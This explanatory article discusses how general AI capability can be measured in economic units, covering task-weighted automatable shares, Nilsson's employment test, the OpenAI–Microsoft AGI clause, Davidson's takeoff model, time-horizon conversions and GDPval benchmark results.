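# Economic value and labor substitution as measures of general AI capability

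## What does it mean to measure AI capability in economic units?

Economic units express AI capability in terms of work replaced or money: the share of people's work that AI can do, the wages paid for that work, the revenue AI earns, or the growth it adds to the economy. Researchers use them because the ability to do many different kinds of mental work, which is roughly what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no unit of its own. In aviation, by contrast, anyone can look up the speed record in miles per hour to see whether aircraft advanced sharply in a given year.

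Most of the numbers that AI developers publish come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Each benchmark covers a narrow skill, such as labeling photographs or repairing software. If a new model gains ten points on one benchmark and loses three on another, there is no common unit for adding the two changes together. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on what might follow human-level AI, treats progress as a rise in an agent's Legg-Hutter score, which is its expected performance across every computable task. The score is theoretical, because nobody can test an agent on every computable task.

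Other proposals start from the human mind. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) lists tasks that test the cognitive abilities common among well-educated people. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper usually called "Levels of AGI", ranks systems by the percentile of skilled adults they match and the range of tasks on which they do so. The AI researcher François Chollet prefers to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a comparison of AGI definitions, that these approaches measure three different quantities. The same system can look close to human level on one and far from it on another.

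### What a jump is

The lack of a unit matters most to people who want to know whether AI will improve steadily or all at once. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that a sudden advance would be more likely to shift power, catch people unprepared and do harm. To find out how common such advances are, it studied the history of other technologies, which required a definition that works for both ships and telegraphs. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of a jump, or discontinuity, by how many years earlier an advance came than expected from the previous rate of progress.

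Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. Today someone reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken a century at the old rate but took five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and anything above that large. Flight airspeed had one jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, put the record 19 years ahead of the earlier trend, or about 300 mph at the previous pace of some 16 mph a year.

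The method needs a measure with a long record and a judgment about the shape of its earlier trend. That judgment can decide the result. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if one assumes that sizes had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if one fits a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster. Short records are also a problem. When AI Impacts examined AlexNet, the 2012 program that set off the boom in neural networks, it had only two years of earlier competition results to extrapolate from, and it found no jump of more than ten years in the error rate. Most AI benchmarks have similarly short records. Their scores also stop at 100%, so when the trend is already near that limit, a new score cannot be a century ahead of it.

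METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) describes as the length of task the model can finish on its own at a given success rate. The success rate is usually 50%, and the length is the time a human expert would need, regardless of how long the model takes. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take an expert four hours. Hours have no ceiling, and one can extrapolate them and count years of progress. But a time horizon is not yet an economic unit, because it doesn't measure how much of people's paid work consists of four-hour tasks or what that work is worth.

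Answering those questions requires an inventory of work, usually O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Economists have long preferred to reason about tasks because a computer rarely takes over a whole job at once; it does some of the job's tasks and leaves or changes the rest. According to *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), in early attempts to forecast automation, people labeled how automatable each of O*NET's occupations and activities was.

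### One tax return, four measures

Researchers have four main candidates for an economic unit of AI capability.

| Measure | What it counts | Where it sits | What moves it besides ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatable share | The share of a stated body of work that AI can do to an acceptable standard | Ability | The choice of tasks and of standard |
| Wage-weighted performance | AI's results on each task, with more importance for tasks on which employers spend more pay | Ability | Differences in pay and employment |
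| Revenue | What customers pay for AI | Adoption and output | Prices, competition, regulation |
| Economic growth | The rise in total output; for the whole world, in gross world product | Output | Everything else that happens in the economy |

The column headed "Where it sits" refers to a chain of events, each of which can happen without the next. AI becomes able to do a task, then becomes able to do it more cheaply than a person, and then people adopt it. The effects appear first in companies' revenue and later, more faintly, in national output.

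As a hypothetical example, a country's tax preparers complete a million similar returns a year. Each return takes three hours, and a preparer earns $50 an hour.

AI has the ability to prepare a tax return once a system given the client's papers can produce one as good as a competent preparer's. The system will normally be a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, files, a budget and a working routine. If a preparer must still spend 12 minutes checking each return, AI can take over 2.8 of the three hours. That adds up to 2.8 million hours a year, for which employers now pay $140 million. An index of automatable work would count all of this work, even if no office had bought the system.

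No office will buy the AI if each return takes $400 worth of computing. If that price drops to $5 and checking the return costs $10, a return that used to cost $150 in labor costs $15. The office then has a reason for labor substitution, which means having AI do work that someone would otherwise pay a person to do.

The office may still delay using AI because its insurer won't cover the AI's mistakes, the law requires a human signature, or its old software doesn't connect to the new system. Economists call the time between when a technology can do a job and when it is put to use the adoption lag. If AI does one return in ten in the first year, the automated share, the part of the work that AI does in practice, is 280,000 hours, or $14 million in wages, which is a tenth of the automatable share.

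The company that sells the system takes in $500,000, less than half a percent of the $140 million at the start of the chain, though both figures describe the same system in the same year. Growth statistics would differ from both, since the preparers may or may not find other work, and the tax trade's sales can fall as returns get cheaper even though its clients receive exactly what they did before.

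The two measures differ in timing as much as in amount. If AI gained the ability overnight, the index of automatable work would jump immediately, while revenue would climb over the following years. Revenue could also rise without any improvement in the model. If a legislature allowed AI to sign tax returns, revenue would rise steeply, and an observer who saw only the sales figures might conclude that AI had become much more capable.

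### From the employment test to a $100 billion threshold

Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed measuring AI by jobs in a 2005 article for *AI Magazine*. He wanted an "employment test" to replace Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. A program would pass Nilsson's test by performing the jobs that people ordinarily perform. Short of that, he wrote in a passage that Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces, progress could be measured by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by ...". This is essentially the automatable share, with jobs in place of tasks.

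Nilsson's employment test covered ordinary jobs, not only desk jobs. His sample included computer programmer, paralegal, financial examiner, dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. He expected some colleagues to call the test far too hard, and replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" He used the same sample in a Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), where he presented the employment test alongside Turing's and credited the jobs to a list of more than 1,500. The list's web address refers to O*NET job codes, so the test probably drew on the same classification of work that researchers use now.

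Nilsson's 2005 article first required that programs do the jobs, but later said that "we can test whether or not we have the capability to automate them". One of his reasons for the change was that many present jobs will vanish anyway, as the making of buggy whips did. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, records the change in a footnote. The change moved the test from adoption to ability. It also exposed a problem with any measure based on a share of work, because the list of jobs itself depends on technology. Once machines do a kind of work cheaply, people move to other work, and a share calculated on the new list of human jobs can fall even though no machine has become less able.

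In its essay, MIRI preferred Nilsson's test to three others, including one in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. It suggested running Nilsson's test by drawing up a standard list of important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, and having the machine take them all. MIRI acknowledged that this would be a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass every exam. In a chapter for the OECD, Ernest Davis raises a different concern about using exams designed for people. These exams are meant to distinguish between human candidates, so a bar exam can leave out skills that every adult has. A machine that passes may still fail at office tasks that require those skills.

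The most widely circulated economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter sets a single threshold, whereas Nilsson proposed a scale. It also requires AI to do better work than people, while Nilsson required only acceptable work. Morris and colleagues place the charter's threshold at their "Exceptional" level, which means matching at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The charter does not specify whether "most" refers to tasks, working hours or wages, or whether manual work counts. Morris and colleagues suspect that manual work does not count, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

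*Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, a commentary on the "Levels of AGI" paper, points out that the charter's definition would have described the internal combustion engine in the early 1900s, when, by the commentary's figure, farming made up 70% of the world's work. The definition also requires high autonomy, which tractors lack. But where work is concentrated in one sector, a narrow machine can take over a large share of it, so a large share is not in itself evidence of generality.

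OpenAI has not always used the economic wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 focused less on AGI than the charter had.

For some years, however, a lot of money depended on what counted as AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 on terms that would end its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces the clause through successive documents and notes that such a contract needs something more concrete than the charter. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed in 2023 to count AGI as achieved only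 when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the contract combined this threshold with a version of the charter's test, which requires AGI to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

The $100 billion figure is a poor measure of capability. It came from the cap on investors' returns, not from an estimate of what human-level AI would be worth. Profit also depends on the price of computing and on what competitors charge. Two companies with equally good tax software might cut prices to compete until neither made a profit, and both would then score low on this measure, however capable their software was. OpenAI was losing money at the time of the report and did not expect an annual profit before 2029.

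The companies have since revised the agreement twice. Under the October 2025 revision, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reported that revenue sharing would continue until the panel verified AGI. A joint statement in February 2026 left the contractual definition of AGI unchanged. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced terms that do not mention AGI. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft will stop paying OpenAI a revenue share. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*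 both interpret this as the end of the AGI clause.

Both companies stood to gain or lose from the verdict, and Aguilera Briones wants such interests disclosed for any definition of AGI. He argues that a criterion written by an interested party is less fit to serve as a public standard, though not necessarily false.

### Potential and deployment

Economic units have two advantages. First, they let us add up unlike skills. Translating a contract and diagnosing a faulty engine have no common score, but employers pay for both, and the pay supplies a weight for each, called a wage weight. Second, they measure something that people outside AI research care about. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) is a benchmark of real projects from many sectors of remote work, built because models were improving fast on tests of knowledge and reasoning and it remained unclear what those gains meant for the automation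 of work.

Pay is still an imperfect weight for intelligence, because it reflects scarcity, bargaining power and custom, and is zero for a parent at home. Morris and colleagues credit the charter with offering a yardstick but doubt that economic value captures all of intelligence. They give the examples of artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, which the market may reward indirectly, through a film's takings or a chief executive's success, but may also miss. *A Definition of AGI* avoids the problem by separating human-level AI from what it calls economy-level AI, and leaves the measurement of the latter to others.

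Morris and colleagues' second objection bears more directly on the chain. One of their six principles for defining AGI is to focus on potential rather than deployment, so a system that can demonstrably do the required tasks should qualify. Requiring a certain level of labor substitution as well would bring in law, social acceptance, ethics and safety, none of which is a fact about what the system can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that a developer might have a system with AGI-level performance internally but, for legal or strategic reasons, not release it widely for some time. Sales figures would not reflect the system's capability during that period.

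The objection applies to revenue, growth and the share of work that has been automated as measures of capability, but not to the share that could be automated. Morris and colleagues draw this distinction when they contrast a definition that requires a level of labor substitution with one that requires only that a system be capable of it. Nilsson had earlier reached the same conclusion through his buggy whip example. Capability can therefore be measured in economic units without measuring deployment.

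Measuring potential without deployment leaves out useful evidence. A test designer picks the tasks, supplies the files and decides what a good answer looks like, so a test can miss problems that an employer would find in a year of real tax returns, such as clients who lose their receipts. A measure of potential also leaves out cost. A system that spends $400 on a $150 return has the potential to do the job, in Morris and colleagues' sense, but it would replace nobody. Some forecasters include cost in the definition. The expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites ask when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. For the full automation of labor, the respondents did not reach even odds until 2116. Both forecasts predate the AI advances of 2026 and may be out of date. Neither depends on sales figures, yet they are 69 years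 apart. Much of what an economic measure shows depends on which work is included and whether it is counted by the task or by the job.

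## How is the share of work that AI can do calculated?

The automatable share is a weighted average. A researcher lists the tasks that make up some body of work, decides which of them AI can do to an acceptable standard, and divides the combined weight of those tasks by the weight of the whole list:

automatable share = Σ wᵢaᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

In this formula, aᵢ is 1 if AI can do task i and 0 if it can't, and the weight wᵢ is how much the task counts. Some researchers let aᵢ take values in between, such as the fraction of a task's time that AI would save. Researchers also have to choose which tasks to include, what "can do" means and where the weights come from, and any of these choices can make the same advance look large or small.

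### Count, hours or wages

Suppose a company's work consists of three tasks, and AI masters A, then B, then C.

| Task | Hours | Pay per hour | Total pay | Gain by count | Gain by hours | Gain by wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | $20 | $1,000 | one third | 50 points | 20 points |
| B | 30 | $40 | $1,200 | one third | 30 points | 24 points |
| C | 20 | $140 | $2,800 | one third | 20 points | 56 points |

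The same AI's progress looks different depending on how tasks are weighted. Counting tasks shows three equal steps, while weighting them by hours puts the biggest advance at A and weighting them by wages puts it at C.

Counting tasks is the hardest method to defend because the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the work. If C is listed as four separate tasks, its share of the total rises from one third to two thirds. Weighting by hours measures how much human time AI could free, and weighting by wages measures how much of the payroll it could free. But a wage weight reflects the pay of whoever does the task now, which may have little to do with the task itself. If the specialist on $140 an hour spends five hours filling in expense forms, the forms get the same weight as 35 hours of task A.

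The choice also matters in real data. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) looked at US tasks that software built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, could help with. These tasks make up about 52% of the wage bill but only 42% of employment. Both figures cover the same AI and the same tasks, so the ten-point gap comes entirely from differences in pay.

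Data on the hours workers spend on each task is also harder to find than the example suggests. O*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes them. Bouquet and Sheffi convert its frequency categories into occurrences per year, up to 2,080 for an hourly task, and assume that within an occupation every occurrence takes equally long. An hourly task therefore gets eight times the weight of a daily one, even if the hourly one takes a minute and the daily one takes all morning. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that this may give too little weight to long, infrequent "deep work".

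The weighting of tasks within an occupation may matter less than the weighting of occupations relative to each other. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) scored nearly 900 occupations and got almost the same results whether they weighted an occupation's tasks equally, by importance or by frequency. Pay differs far more between a dishwasher and a software developer than time does between two of the developer's tasks, so an index for the whole economy is more sensitive to wage weights than an index for one job is to time weights.

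### Which tasks, and to what standard

Many tasks in O*NET are too broad for a yes-or-no answer about whether AI can do them. For example, one task listed for tax preparers is to prepare, or help prepare, "simple to complex tax returns". Dominski and colleagues point out that this covers gathering the client's documents, computing taxable income, entering data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorizing the submission. AI may be good at some of these and bad at others. They had a language model split O*NET's 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks and estimate what share of a task's time each subtask takes.

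The problem is worse in new occupations. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the closest O*NET occupation to an AI researcher includes analyzing problems that involve "computer hardware and software", which describes almost everything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run and catching faults as they emerge. It tried to split any task whose parts AI might take over at very different times. Even a good list of human tasks can mislead, because AI systems might not need to do some of them, such as writing memos to summarize findings for other researchers.

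The standard of success matters just as much. In the earlier example, a tax return that used to take three hours now needs only 12 minutes of a preparer's checking. If the standard is a finished return with no person involved, the task scores 0%. If the score is the fraction of time saved, the task scores 93%. If AI only has to halve the time, the task scores 100%.

The best-known figures on AI and work come from the 2023 paper "GPTs are GPTs", by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. They called a task "exposed" if an LLM, or software built on one, would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. They found that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had half or more. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of this work, explains that people and an LLM judged the tasks, and that the results describe what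 was feasible with the models of early 2023. People still cite the scores, often without giving the date.

An exposure score differs from both the share of work that AI could automate and the share it has automated. If AI halved the time needed for A, B and C, all of the company's work would be exposed, but people would still have to put in 50 of the 100 hours. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), which uses the Eloundou data to compare exposure with working conditions, stresses that the scores do not record workers completing tasks with AI. Eloundou and her colleagues were clear about what exposure meant, but Imas observes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that people who hear that a job is "80% exposed" tend to picture 80% of it disappearing. According to Bouquet and Sheffi, the 2023 paper weighted tasks equally or gave an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of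 its supplemental ones, so its percentages are not percentages of working time or pay.

In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) weight skills by wages and estimate that AI can perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year. They count a skill as automatable if there are tools that a language model can use to perform the relevant tasks. They catalogued more than 13,000 tools, had language models infer from the tools' descriptions which skills each one covers, and reviewed the results by hand. They did not check whether an employer would accept the tools' work. They describe the index as a maximum, since one demonstration in one setting is enough for a skill to count, but also as conservative, since it covers only tools already in production and leaves out robots. It is hard to know which description is more accurate without testing the work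 itself.

Chopra and colleagues contrast the 11.7% with a "Surface Index" of 2.2%, which they present as today's visible adoption. Both numbers measure potential automation rather than actual automation. The Surface Index applies the same method to computing and technology occupations only, so the fivefold gap comes from which occupations are counted. As a check, Chopra and colleagues sorted the states into three tiers by Surface Index and again by how much people there use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The tiers matched for 69% of states, compared with about a third expected from random sorting. This is decent evidence that the index identifies states with a lot of technology work, but not that 11.7% is the right level for the country.

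Imas's more basic objection is that all such sums treat tasks as separable. If customers will pay only for A, B and C together, and AI can do only A and B, the automatable share is 44% by wages, but AI can't complete any order on its own. I think the sum still measures how much labor AI could take over while people do the rest, which here is 80 of the 100 hours. It doesn't measure how many jobs AI could do alone, or how much more a company would produce, since workers with fewer tasks can do the remaining ones better.

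### Old weights or current ones

The weights change once AI takes over a task. Suppose the price of task A falls by 95% after automation and the company buys as much of it as before. Spending on A falls from $1,000 to $50, total spending falls from $5,000 to $4,050, and A's share falls from 20% to about 1%.

An index that uses current spending would therefore stand at 1% just after AI learned to do a fifth of the work. If B's price then fell in the same way, the index would reach only 4%, and it would rise to 100% once AI mastered C. With the original weights, it would have gone from 20% to 44% to 100%. Under current weights, the early advances barely raise the index, and the last one accounts for nearly all of the measured progress.

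Weighting tasks by current wages would be even worse. If companies automate each task as soon as AI can do it, nobody earns wages for the automated tasks, so those tasks have no weight. The index then stays at zero until there are no wages left to weight by.

The fall in A's share depends on the assumption that quantities stay fixed. If the company's customers bought twenty times as much of A because of the low price, spending on it would be back at $1,000. But when demand grows less than prices fall, the budget increasingly shifts from tasks that AI can do to tasks that it can't. Economists call this a Baumol effect, and it also complicates the price indexes behind GDP.

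Weights from a fixed base year are better for tracking ability, because the index then moves only when AI becomes able to do another task on the list. But the list becomes outdated. Suppose that after automating A and B, the company pays people $2,000 to supervise the AI, a task that didn't exist before. The base-year index excludes this task and stays at 44%. If a researcher adds it to the list, the share drops to 31%, which is Nilsson's buggy whip problem again. Publishing the index for both the old and new lists in the year of the change would at least let readers see how much of the movement comes from the list.

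The most developed use of base-year weights is Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, written in 2023 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson wanted to know how quickly AI would go from being economically important to being able to replace all human mental work. He measures this as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. The weight of a task is the money people earned while doing it in 2020, divided by everything people earned that year:

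weight of task T = (dollars everyone earned doing T) ÷ (dollars everyone earned)

"Cognitive" work includes any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts but turning the wrench doesn't. "Readily" means that organizations would find it profitable to adapt their software and routines to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. An AI can "automate" a task only if it can perform the task and there is enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone doing it.

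Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, he explains that a single success such as self-driving vehicles might account for 5%, while by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. He values the 20% at roughly $10 trillion a year, assuming that workers receive about half of a world output of $100 trillion. In his simulations, the median time from 20% to 100% was about three years, and the middle 80% of runs took between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

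These are forecasts from a model, and Davidson says that the share itself mostly cannot be measured today. He had no test of AI across all cognitive tasks, so he estimated the share at the time from valuations of the AI market, which ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion. Automating 1% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year, so he inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1%. Inferring ability from market size works only if companies quickly adopt AI wherever it is profitable.

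He also leaves out the cost of running the AI, arguing that computing power equal to a human brain's already costs only about $10 an hour. He concedes that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive, in which case tracking when automation becomes profitable would make more sense.

### The ceiling at 100%

The share of tasks that AI can do can't rise above 100%, however good AI becomes. An accountant's task scores 1 when AI matches a competent accountant, even if AI also does the work a thousand times faster or finds savings that no accountant would have found. Like a benchmark score, an index at 95% can rise only five more points, however large the next advance. To get around this limit, Davidson switches to a different measure once AI can do every cognitive task, which is how many such systems the world's computers could run. He takes ten billion as the point at which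 AI's collective abilities significantly exceed humanity's.

Another solution is to track the share of work that only people can do. Going from 90% to 99% automatable is a gain of 9 percentage points, and going from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of only 0.9, but each step cuts the human-only share to a tenth of its previous size. Progress on this measure can continue indefinitely, although the measure still doesn't capture improvement at tasks AI has already mastered.

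### From time horizons to a share of work

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the human-only share to study whether AI could speed up its own development. He needed to know how fast AI was taking over AI research, but nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own research and development into 378 categories weighted by staff time, but has released only the totals. Tadepalli instead converted METR's time horizons, which are public, into a share of tasks.

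He makes four assumptions. The difficulty of a task is the time a human expert needs for it. A model can do every task up to a certain length, its time horizon, and none that is longer. Each task counts in proportion to its hours, so a ten-hour task weighs ten times as much as a one-hour task. And above some length h₀, the hours follow a Pareto distribution, the same type of curve that economists use for large fortunes, in which every doubling of length leaves the same fraction of the remaining hours above it. It follows that

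1 − α = F₀ × (h ÷ h₀)⁻ᵏ

where α is the automatable share, h is the time horizon, F₀ is the fraction of hours in tasks longer than h₀, and k describes how quickly long tasks thin out. Tadepalli sets h₀ at four hours and estimates k at 1.31 from METR's tasks. Each doubling of the horizon then automates 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, or about 60%, of the work that only people could do before.

If METR's tasks made up all work, a model with a four-hour horizon could do 26% of it, because tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours. The formula gives 70% for an eight-hour horizon, 88% for 16 hours and 95% for 32 hours. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and at that pace the share would rise by 44, 18 and then 7 percentage points with each successive doubling. If a single new model instead multiplied the horizon by eight, the share would rise by 69 points from a four-hour start but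 by less than five from a 32-hour start. In both cases, the model would take over 93% of the work that only humans could do before.

Little data supports the conversion for long tasks, where it matters most. Only 15 of the 96 tasks in Tadepalli's sample take longer than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5. Tasks longer than eight hours make up 37% of the sample's hours, but the formula gives 30%, so it makes AI look somewhat more capable than a direct count would. When Tadepalli fits the curve from one hour upward, k falls to 0.52 and a doubling automates only 30% of what remains. When he uses the working times of open-source programmers, k rises to 1.87 and a doubling automates 73%. The choice of weights also affects k, since counting METR's tasks instead of their hours raises it from 1.31 to 1.74.

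I find the second assumption harder to accept than the Pareto curve. Length is surely not the only thing that makes research difficult. Epoch AI gives the example of a researcher who coordinates five projects with a million lines of code and no clear criterion of success. METR's tasks, which have a clearly defined scope and automatic scoring, include little work like this. METR's usual horizon also requires only a 50% success rate. Tadepalli replies that an 80% standard gives a shorter horizon but the same doubling time. The choice of standard therefore doesn't affect his estimate of how fast human-only work is shrinking, but it does affect any estimate of the percentage of research AI can do now.

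Like all such shares, the share in his model doesn't measure how far AI surpasses people at a task. If AI became better than the best human researchers at choosing what to study, he would count that as a gain in efficiency, meaning more research from each unit of computing, and the share of tasks would stay the same.

### Are ratings measurements?

All the indexes above except Tadepalli's rely on judgments about what AI can do. A person or a language model reads a one-sentence description of a task and scores it, without testing whether an AI can do the task. Epoch AI rates its research tasks from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement), and calls these ratings "quite subjective".

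Raters agree on a good deal. Dominski and colleagues had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rate every subtask for four generations of AI, from the machine learning that came before ChatGPT to the agents of 2026. The task scores from any two of the models had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.91. The ratings also bear some relation to what people do at work. Across 141 occupations, the rise in a job's score over the four generations had a correlation of 0.71 with the percentage of its workers who say they use generative AI. The older Eloundou scores had a similar correlation with that percentage, at 0.73. These figures suggest that the ratings are more than guesswork.

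A correlation shows whether scores fall in a similar order, but it would be the same if every score were half as high. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) compares three models that rated some 17,900 O*NET tasks, and each gave a zero to between 42% and 44% of them. For the remaining tasks, one model's average score was about 60, while the other two averaged 52. Asking the same model again doesn't settle which model is right. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), which scores tasks in British occupations, points out that repetition shows how stable one rater is, and that only a panel of different raters can show how much the answer depends on the choice of rater.

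Human experts are not a more reliable standard. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) studied a related question, how much of each O*NET task consists of producing something rather than judging it. Language models rated the tasks, and four people rated 200 of them without seeing the models' scores. The models' scores correlated at 0.81 with the human average and predicted the other raters' scores better than any one person's scores did. But the people disagreed so widely that Gan concluded no single correct value exists for a task.

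This matters little for ranking occupations but a great deal for detecting a jump, because a jump is a change in the level of the scores. In Dominski and colleagues' data, the average score across occupations rises from 12 before ChatGPT to 27 with chatbots, 36 with models that reason step by step, and 45 with agents. OpenAI's model gave the highest scores of the three to the earliest generation and the lowest to agents, and Anthropic's did the opposite, so the raters disagreed most about how much the newest generation had added. All three also relied on a written description of what each generation can do. If that description overstates what agents can do, the index will show a jump that did not happen.

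Using a pass mark can make a difference in scores look larger. The average score rose from 27 for chatbots to 45 for agents, while the share of tasks scoring at least 50 rose from 8% to 41%. Someone who counted every task scoring at least 50 as one AI can do would report that agents can do about five times as many tasks as chatbots, even though many of the added tasks may have moved only from just below 50 to just above it.

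Testing AI on real work still requires someone to judge whether the output, such as a tax return, is good enough, but that person can check the output itself for mistakes. GDPval, a benchmark built from the tasks of 44 occupations, works this way.

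## How good is AI at the tasks of particular occupations?

OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025 to compare AI's work with that of experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. Judges rated the work of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as good as or better than the professional's in about 14% of comparisons. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, the figure was 85%.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is named after gross domestic product (GDP), which was the starting point for choosing its tasks, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). The researchers began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, such as manufacturing, finance and health care. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it. An AI model then classified the occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or non-digital,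 and the researchers kept the occupation if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, giving more weight to frequent and important tasks. From each sector, they chose the five remaining occupations with the highest total pay. Retail trade had only four, so GDPval covers 44 occupations rather than 45.

The score does not weight occupations by GDP or wages. Each occupation has 30 tasks in the full set and five in the 220-task "gold subset" used for the published scores. Patwardhan and colleagues describe no further weighting, so each occupation counts for 1/44 of the result. US general and operations managers earn $477 billion a year in total, and concierges earn $1.8 billion. If AI went from losing every task to winning every task in either occupation, its score would rise by 2.3 points. With wage weights, the same improvement would add about 16 points for managers and less than 0.1 points for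 concierges.

GDPval is therefore a test of work in well-paid digital occupations, and its score does not measure a share of GDP or wages. Nor does winning 85% of the comparisons show that an AI can do 85% of the work in these occupations, because the gold subset involves only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues checked it against.

### A manual for a golf club

The task writers had worked in the occupation for 14 years on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than a tenth of applicants. Each writer based a request on real work, attached any files needed, and supplied their own finished product, called the deliverable. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times, checking, among other things, that a colleague could complete it with the material provided. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

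Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 conference poster on GDPval reproduces one of the concierge tasks. A private golf club in Hawaii lets new and prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The AI has to write the concierge team's manual for booking these stays. It receives one Word document with the reservation steps and another with screenshots of the booking software. It must turn them into a PDF that covers every step, shows the right screenshot for each, looks professionally branded and works in print and on a screen.

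Another expert from the occupation reads the request and the files, then compares the AI's deliverable with the human one without being told which is which. The expert can prefer either or call it a tie. Each model produced three deliverables per task, and three experts graded each one. This gave nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model, each taking more than an hour. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert rated the AI's work as good as or better than the human's.

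Experts often disagreed. Their agreement averaged 71%, counting identical verdicts as full agreement and cases where only one grader called a tie as half. The blinding was also imperfect, since xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Appearance seems to affect verdicts a lot. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that graders may prefer work with a neat layout even when the content is no better. This is consistent with an OpenAI experiment in which a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files thoroughly, mainly for formatting errors, raised its win rate by five points.

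### Was progress linear?

Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models had improved "roughly linearly over time". They give these win rates, which leave out ties: 12.5% for GPT-4o (May 2024), 29.1% for o4-mini and 35.2% for o3 (both April 2025), and 39.0% for GPT-5 (August 2025). A straight line from GPT-4o to GPT-5 passes through 32% in April 2025, between the win rates of the two models released that month. But with only four models and three release dates, many other curves would fit about as well.

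Most later results are win-or-tie rates. *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, an article republished by BusinessGhana, reports the 13.7% for GPT-4o. The GPT-5.2 results are from Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), and the newest are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Model | Release | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 13.7% |
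| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

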